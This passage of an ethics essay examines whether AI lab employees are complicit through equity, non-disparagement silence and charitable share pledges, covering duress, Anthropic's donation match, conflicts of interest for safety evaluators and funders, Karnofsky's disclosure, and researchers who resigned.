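Staying silent can contribute to a wrong in a way that merely owning shares can't. If a warning from Jonas would bring in a regulator, his silence helps the managers carry on, and he knows it. That could be enough to make him complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account. Aquinas took a narrower view, holding that silence made people participants in a theft only if they had a duty to speak. A safety tester clearly has that duty, because reporting failures is the job. Jonas has a weaker duty, because he knows something that the people in danger need to know and can't find out for themselves. A colleague who has only heard a rumour, or who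 could add nothing to what newspapers have already printed, is much less culpable.

When Jonas signs, he gives up the freedom to warn people later, including about things he doesn't know yet, though he hasn't yet withheld a warning. Kokotajlo wanted to keep that freedom. Secrecy makes the promise worse because anyone who asks what Jonas thinks of the lab may take his silence for approval. In the discussion that simeon_c started, one participant thought that signing such an agreement should usually rule people out of leadership positions in AI safety. Another, who had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, one of them just to give a talk at its office, thought this much too strict for ordinary agreements of that kind. But he agreed that a secret promise not to disparage a lab should probably disqualify someone from any role where people might read their silence about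 the lab as a good sign. That seems right whether or not the person is to blame for signing, because an evaluator who signed under heavy pressure is still bound not to criticize the lab publicly.

The pressure does affect how much blame Jonas deserves. The lab is threatening to take away shares that are already his unless he promises to stay silent. A leaver who makes the same promise in return for three months' severance could have refused without losing anything they had earned. That person may therefore have a weaker excuse than Jonas, even though they had less money at stake and their company behaved better than his.

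How far the threat excuses Jonas's silence depends partly on what he would have left. He might have a paid-off house and another job waiting, while a colleague with a tenth of his shares might have debts and a sick child. The colleague would lose less but have the better excuse. If only the size of the loss counted, the richest leavers would have the best excuse. Criminal law is stricter and generally accepts duress only when someone threatens death or serious injury, but most people would make some allowance for a person who faces losing nearly everything they own.

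Whether Jonas's silence is excusable also depends on what he would have said. One online defender of the people who signed asked who would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read. That is a fair defence of someone with ordinary complaints about a chief executive. Kokotajlo's refusal probably went beyond duty, and others did nothing terrible by signing. But if Jonas knows that a model now on sale can help someone make a weapon, $4 million is a poor reason not to warn the people that weapon might kill. A threat against public criticism also doesn't excuse him for ignoring a safer route, such as a confidential report to the attorney general.

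The threat can excuse Jonas's signature more easily than the years of silence that follow. A promise made under threat of losing your property has little moral force, so if Jonas says the lab forced him to sign, he can't also say that honour obliges him to stay quiet. The former OpenAI employee at METR gave a better reason for keeping to such agreements, which was to build a reputation that would lead labs to trust them with confidential information. That could also serve the public if it helps an evaluator get access to dangerous models. Without such a reason, Jonas is staying quiet out of fear, which excuses him only while the threat remains.

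OpenAI withdrew its main threat against most former staff in an email on 23 May 2024. In the following weeks, they could reasonably distrust the email, which might not be binding and left them unsure about tender offers. That doubt was a weaker excuse for silence by late 2026, after OpenAI had let former staff sell shares in another large sale. Many who stayed silent may have had nothing alarming to report, or may have believed that their confidentiality agreements still covered what they knew.

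Owning shares is separate from signing or staying silent. After OpenAI backed down, Kokotajlo could keep his units and go on criticising the company. If Jonas warns the public and keeps his $4 million, he may still owe the victims the part that came from skipped tests, but nobody can accuse him of hiding the danger. Mira owns no shares and might keep the danger secret out of loyalty to her friends at the lab. Her silence would help the managers as much as Jonas's would, and she couldn't say that they had threatened to take away her pay.

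The excuse is even weaker for someone who stays at the lab and keeps quiet until the next shares vest. The hypothetical engineer's unvested options are pay for work the engineer hasn't done yet. Nobody is threatening to take back pay the engineer has already earned, so the engineer's choice is closer to accepting severance in exchange for a promise of silence than to the choice Kokotajlo faced.

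## Does giving the shares away, or giving them up, answer the charges?

An employee waiting quietly for the next options to vest could remove the temptation by refusing them or promising them to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff have promised some of their equity to charity. Under a donation match, the company adds its own shares to those an employee gives, as Canelakes reported from plan documents that Anthropic filed before listing.

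### What people at Anthropic have promised

Earlier staff can pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give. For staff who joined later, apparently from 2025 on, it matches gives one for one, up to a quarter of their equity. The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the match would add another $53 billion.

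Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. At those figures, it comes to about 558 million shares, or roughly 3% of the company, which shrinks everyone else's stake. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for this giving. When an employee pledges 50 shares and 200 go to charity, other shareholders therefore fund part of the gift.

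The matching shares are Class N shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic explains in its filing that these shares have no votes but generally turn into ordinary voting shares when their holder sells them to an outsider. A charity that keeps them gets the money without a say in the company.

Many of the gifts will go through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where donors can't take back what they give but still advise when and where the money goes. Charities may wait a long time for this money, because the funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year and most staff can't give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

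One Anthropic employee described making a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the most the match would cover, and hoped to give away most of the rest too. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. But the filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not decided when to give the money or who will receive it.

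If the founders keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each on average. They can also keep control, because a special share gives them together 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder helps decide how to cast those votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing, so they could give away the other 98% without losing that influence.

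Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". In one online discussion, a sceptic offered an even-money bet that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give away less than $1 billion before June 2027. The sceptic would probably win even if Amodei is sincere, because the founders can't sell or give away any large part of their shares until about mid-May.

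OpenAI's staff are less able to give, because their company is unlisted and controls when they can sell. Their simplest option is to sell shares in a tender offer and donate the cash.

### Can a gift settle a debt?

Suppose Jonas's lab offers the three-for-one match. His 40,000 shares are worth $4 million, and $400,000 of that value comes from the skipped tests. He pledges half of the shares, and the lab adds 60,000 more. A charity that hands out malaria nets receives $8 million, but the people the model hurt receive nothing.

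If Jonas owed a neighbour $400,000 and gave the money to a hospital, he would still owe the neighbour. On Butt's principle, he could pay the victims $200,000 from his remaining 20,000 shares without being worse off than if the managers had run the tests. He has already given away the other $200,000. Barry and Wiens would be more lenient towards someone who had innocently spent a gain, but Jonas knew about the tests, so he can hardly claim to have given the money away in good faith.

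Jonas's donation counts for more under other theories. Couto's beneficiary-centred version of the principle requires only that people give up what they gained from a wrong, so the donation would cover half of Jonas's gain even though none of it goes to victims. Knight thinks lucky people owe something to the badly off in general, and a child at risk of malaria is a better candidate for help than most people with a legal claim against an AI lab. If Knight is right, Jonas may have given far more than he owed.

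If a lab has hurt nobody so far, a donor could try to compensate the public by reducing the danger. Nobody can show that a grant to AI safety researchers has cut the risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point, but such a gift is at least meant to help the people the lab endangered. AsiaOne reported that the charities hoping for lab money work on causes from global health to animal welfare, and a gift to animal welfare does nothing for the people an AI accident would harm.

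The match may even discourage donors from making the most fitting gift, because it covers only registered charities, which can't pay for election campaigns under American law. The employee with the binding pledge later wondered whether it had been a mistake, because political giving might do more good than charitable giving, even with the tax relief and the match. Barry and Wiens hold that beneficiaries can meet their duty by reforming the practice that wronged people. A donor who believes that only legislation can slow the race between labs might better pursue that reform with unmatched money.

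In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders' pledge to give away 80% is a serious answer to that worry. It changes who ends up with the money, but doesn't settle whether the lab had any right to take the risks involved in making it. The founders have never presented the pledge as compensation for those risks.

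### Does giving clean the money?

If taint spreads by contact, the match makes the problem worse, because charities receive 200 tainted shares instead of 50. It makes more sense to ask what a gift shows about the giver, or whether it changes how the giver uses the gain.

Unterreiner's theory is the most favorable to donors. If the wrong is using the gain to enrich oneself, employees who give away half their shares avoid it for that half. They still get benefits such as tax relief and the gratitude of people they admire, but few would consider that enrichment.

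A pledge to donate shares is weaker evidence of someone's attitude to a wrong. An employee who signed one in their first week, before anyone had skipped a test, showed generosity and perhaps recognized a good deal, but didn't show what they would tolerate from their managers. A donor who wanted to make that clear would have to say so, or give to people who could do something about the tests.

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that they had done it to avoid profiting personally. That removes any suspicion that they want the money for themselves. But they would presumably still be pleased if the stake doubled in value, because it could then pay for more of the nonprofit's work.

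A donor-advised fund may keep a gift for years before passing it on, and whether that matters depends mostly on what the fund holds in the meantime. If the fund sells the shares on arrival and keeps the money in bonds, the gift no longer ties the donor to the lab, and the delay hurts only the charities. A donor who asks the fund to keep the shares because they might triple is still betting on the lab. A delay is also harder to defend for someone who expects AI to change everything within a few years. One critic told the employee with the binding pledge that there was no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ended before the money was given away. Adam Nash, who runs a donor-advised fund company called Daffy, expects people who work in AI to give sooner than earlier generations did, though his business gives him a reason to hope so.

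### A larger stake in the share price

Pledging shares to charity may not reduce an employee's conflict of interest. The employee has fewer shares to lose, but may also care about the charity, and Anthropic's match makes the charity's stake much bigger. Suppose two employees each start with 100 shares, one on the earlier matching terms and one on the later, and both pledge the most that Anthropic will match.

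| | Personal shares | Charitable shares | Personal loss if the price falls by $10 | Charitable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 100 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Later terms: 25 pledged, 25 added | 75 | 50 | $750 | $500 |
| Earlier terms: 50 pledged, 150 added | 50 | 200 | $500 | $2,000 |

On the earlier terms, the pledge raises the number of shares at stake from 100 to 250. How much this matters depends on *c*, the value the employee places on a dollar for the charity relative to a dollar of their own. Their stake was 100 shares before the pledge and is equivalent to 50 + 200*c* shares afterwards, so it grows if *c* is above a quarter. On the later terms, it becomes equivalent to 75 + 50*c* shares, so it grows only if *c* is above a half.

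An employee with a *c* below a quarter would have had little reason to pledge, because they would have been giving up 50 of their own shares for something they valued less. So anyone who pledged for the charity's sake has at least as much at stake in the share price as before. But someone who doesn't care much about the charity might pledge for tax relief or to look generous, and for them the pledge does reduce the conflict.

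Staff may also find it harder to resist the influence of shares they plan to give away than of shares they plan to keep. Most people would be ashamed to catch themselves approving a doubtful model for the sake of a bigger house. They could more easily feel good about approving it if a lower share price would mean fewer malaria nets. The same thought could keep someone quiet about a danger they saw clearly, or give their colleagues a respectable way to ask them not to speak.

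Some staff have apparently increased their stakes so that they can give more. The employee with the binding pledge, who helps colleagues plan their gifts, believed that many who could sell some equity early had used the proceeds to exercise more options. For tax reasons, this would let them give much more later if the share price rose, but it also left them with more to lose if the price fell.

The same employee replied that their colleagues want to fund much the same causes and have vastly more equity. The employee reckoned that, even if they had owned nothing, they would have had 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

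If anything, 99% is too low. By TechCrunch's figures, staff pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares. The 200 charitable shares in the example are one four-millionth of that. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 847 million, and its board may add 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. The first rise, to $124.50, could bring the fund more than $40 billion in new stock. Someone who cares equally about every dollar that goes to charity would hardly notice their own pledge next to these sums.

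But the reply also implies, unhelpfully for a lab, that refusing equity wouldn't free an employee from the conflict, and that paying safety evaluators in cash wouldn't free them from it either. Mira owns no shares, but if she worked at Anthropic and favored the same charities as her colleagues, she would still have billions of dollars depending on the share price. A $10 fall in that price would reduce the value of the staff's gifts alone by about $8 billion.

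People probably don't care equally about every charitable dollar, though. Most donors want to choose where their money goes, which is presumably why they like donor-advised funds. An employee who has promised a clinic $2 million may worry about that clinic and never think about the Public Benefit Fund. So the pledge probably adds more to the conflict than the reply allows, and colleagues' pledges add something too. Donors can reduce the conflict from their own pledges by telling the fund to sell the shares as soon as it receives them, but this doesn't help with shares that are still locked or unvested.

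### What the money does to its recipients

Charities have been preparing for Anthropic's listing for some time. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that a dollar given immediately was worth more than one given after the listing, when the causes he cared about might have plenty of money. He planned his own donations accordingly.

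This is sensible advice for one donor, but if people outside the labs give early and then turn to other causes, the charities they leave behind will depend more heavily on lab money. For a charity that buys malaria nets, that is only a financial risk, as it would be with any volatile donor. By TechCrunch's method, Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, were worth about $156 billion on the day trading began and $12 billion less two trading days later.

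Donations from lab staff create a conflict of interest for groups that study or criticise the labs. Imagine an organisation that tests AI models on a budget of $10 million a year, $4 million of which comes from funds that Anthropic staff advise and that still hold Anthropic stock. It finds something alarming in a new model. If publishing lowers the share price by 10%, the organisation might lose $400,000. If the donors feel betrayed and stop giving, it will lose the whole $4 million. Selling the shares promptly would protect the organisation from a fall in their price, but the donors could still stop giving.

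The donors in this example might have no intention of punishing a critic, and many of them give to safety groups because they want their employer's work checked. But the testers would still know who paid them. The testers could limit how much they take from staff of any one lab, or let an intermediary choose the grants so that no donor decides whether to renew them. At the least, they could disclose the money, as journalists do. Transformer, which covers AI, noted in its article that Kaufman had donated to its publisher.

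Some of the larger funders of AI safety work have similar ties. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grant-maker that Tuna and Moskovitz formed, has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, some of it for AI safety. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These organisations may be right, and may have held their views before anyone at a lab was rich. But a senator who hears them argue for a rule that would suit Anthropic better than its rivals should still know where their money came from.

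Jonas's gift also raises a problem under the beneficiary pays principle. Of the $8 million he sent to the malaria charity, $800,000 exists only because his managers skipped the tests. The charity is an innocent beneficiary, and on Butt's principle it could owe that sum to the people the model hurt if nobody better placed would pay. It would have to take the money from children who need nets. Most people would rather Jonas paid, which is a reason for him to pay those people before he starts giving.

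### Karnofsky's disclosure

Holden Karnofsky faced these problems before most lab staff had much money to give. He helped to build Open Philanthropy, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In April 2024 he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the think tank, where he would work on early warning signs of danger from AI. He no longer did much grant-making, and he thought Open Philanthropy would be better off without confusion about his role, especially given his marriage.

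Adam Scholl, who later asked Carlsmith a similar question, replied that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about the conflict, such as selling equity for cash.

Karnofsky answered that his wife did not currently plan to part with all her equity, and that the decision was hers. He said the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them all up could affect how Anthropic was run. He also doubted that doing so would make much difference, since nobody would consider him impartial while he was married to the company's president. He said the conflict "isn't going away" and asked readers to weigh it for themselves while judging his arguments on their merits.

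His point about the marriage is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that the equity adds nothing. A husband who hopes his wife's company does well already has a reason to go easy on it, and expecting to share in several billion dollars gives him another. The point about votes was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A founder who sold all their shares then might have handed power to investors who cared less about safety, but the special share now lets the founders give away nearly all their shares and keep their votes.

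Karnofsky could also point out that he had publicly written that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. That is better evidence than a promise to be fair. But he might still have advocated something stricter without the equity, and neither he nor his readers could easily detect that kind of influence.

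He disclosed the conflict thoroughly. He used to open meetings by mentioning it if he thought someone there might not know. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace states on his profile that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who used to work at OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy, and that the company had not announced the hire. Joining the company simplified his position in one respect, because people generally expect Anthropic's staff to have an interest in it.

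### Refusing, selling and stepping back

Refusing equity from the start does more than any pledge. An employee who refuses it gains nothing when the share price rises, so they have no gain to repay, and they risk only their job if they give a warning. But the refusal doesn't help anyone the lab has hurt, because it leaves the other shareholders with slightly more. It also doesn't change the employee's work or any responsibility they have for it.

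The money that an employee turns down could also have done some good. Carlsmith wrote in the discussion that followed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that many altruistic people should probably be glad that some of Anthropic's leaders and safety staff had not refused their equity, though he added that this depended on how much they ended up giving and where. This argument is fair for an engineer with little say over releases, but much weaker for someone whose judgment the public relies on, because other people can fund malaria nets but few can give a trustworthy verdict on a dangerous model.

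Another Anthropic employee had considered irrevocably giving away all their equity, or never taking possession of it, so that the company would have at least one person whom nobody could suspect of this bias if a crisis came. A lab might not need many such people, but it would need them before the crisis, in jobs where others would listen to them.

Selling early is the next best option for someone who has already accepted shares. It can be expensive if the price later rises, as the hypothetical engineer found, but it eases the conscience and is also prudent, because few financial advisers would tell anyone to keep nearly all their wealth in one company.

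The timing of the decision to sell matters. At a listed company, an employee who learns about a serious failed test and sells before the public hears of it may be breaking the law on insider trading. The employee may therefore be unable to sell legally when the conflict of interest is strongest. Employees can avoid this problem by setting up a plan in advance, for example to sell a fixed number of shares every month whatever happens. A lab could make such plans the default for everyone who evaluates risk.

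Spreading the proceeds across many companies removes most of the remaining financial interest. Someone with $1 million in Anthropic stock loses about $114,000 if the share price falls $10 from $87.64. With the same amount in a broad fund that holds 2% of its assets in Anthropic, they would lose about $2,300. A general halt to AI development would reduce the fund's value more than a fall in Anthropic's price alone, because it would also hit chipmakers and the big technology firms. Scholl thought that people who assess risk at the labs should ideally sell those shares too, but he accepted that AI is hard to separate from the rest of the market and that staff have far more influence over their own company's value than over any other's.

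An employee could instead keep the shares and step back from decisions that affect their value, as judges do when a case involves a company they own part of. This would change nothing for a cook, who makes no such decisions, but for an evaluator it amounts to giving up the job. A chief executive can't do it at all, since almost everything a lab decides affects its value. If everyone with shares stepped back at a company that pays nearly everyone in shares, hardly anybody would be left to decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is only a partial substitute, because its trustees elect directors and don't read test results.

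### Leaving, with or without the shares

Two researchers who left Anthropic around the start of September 2026 publicly explained why. Coxon, whom Bengio quoted in his letter, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his view, neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He told Axios that he had resigned two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described this as giving up his equity to leave.

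If Coxon's grant followed the usual schedule, he left after about ten of the twelve months he needed to earn the first quarter of it. He could have waited until November, collected the options and then published the same warning. By leaving when he did, he made it very hard to say that money had shaped what he wrote about Anthropic, although any equity he had earned at OpenAI would be a separate matter. His sacrifice doesn't show that he was right, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

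Some staff could also agree with Coxon and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that the most senior staff were the most worried. Both presumably own shares, which counts against the idea that equity silences everyone who has it. But they were describing a general danger that investors had already heard about many times. They would face more pressure if they were reporting a specific failed test days before a release.

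Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about a week before Coxon's announcement to join METR, which tests AI models. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders need to be able to check what the labs are doing. He did not mention his shares.

Kokotajlo had to risk his vested equity to speak. Most people who leave Anthropic don't face that choice because they keep their vested equity, so they can resign in protest and remain rich. It is hard to see why a person should have to give back honest pay for past work before criticising an employer, though some people will find it hypocritical to protest and keep the money.

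However, they do go on benefiting. Suppose that Jonas leaves with his 40,000 shares, and a year later his old managers skip another round of tests, which adds $5 to the share price. He gains $200,000 from a wrong he had no part in, except through whatever his old work still contributes to the models. His position is then much the same as that of the engineer's sister, except that he knows the managers and has good reason to suspect what they are doing. If he finds out and keeps the shares in the hope of further gains, Pasternak could fairly call him a voluntary beneficiary. To stop gaining from the lab's work, he would have to sell the shares as well as leave.

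His next job also matters. If Jonas goes to teach physics, his shares are mostly a problem for his own conscience. If he joins an organisation that tests his old lab's models, he takes the conflict of interest with him, and he may have more influence over the share price than he had as one engineer among thousands. He should sell his shares before he starts, or let somebody else test that lab's models.
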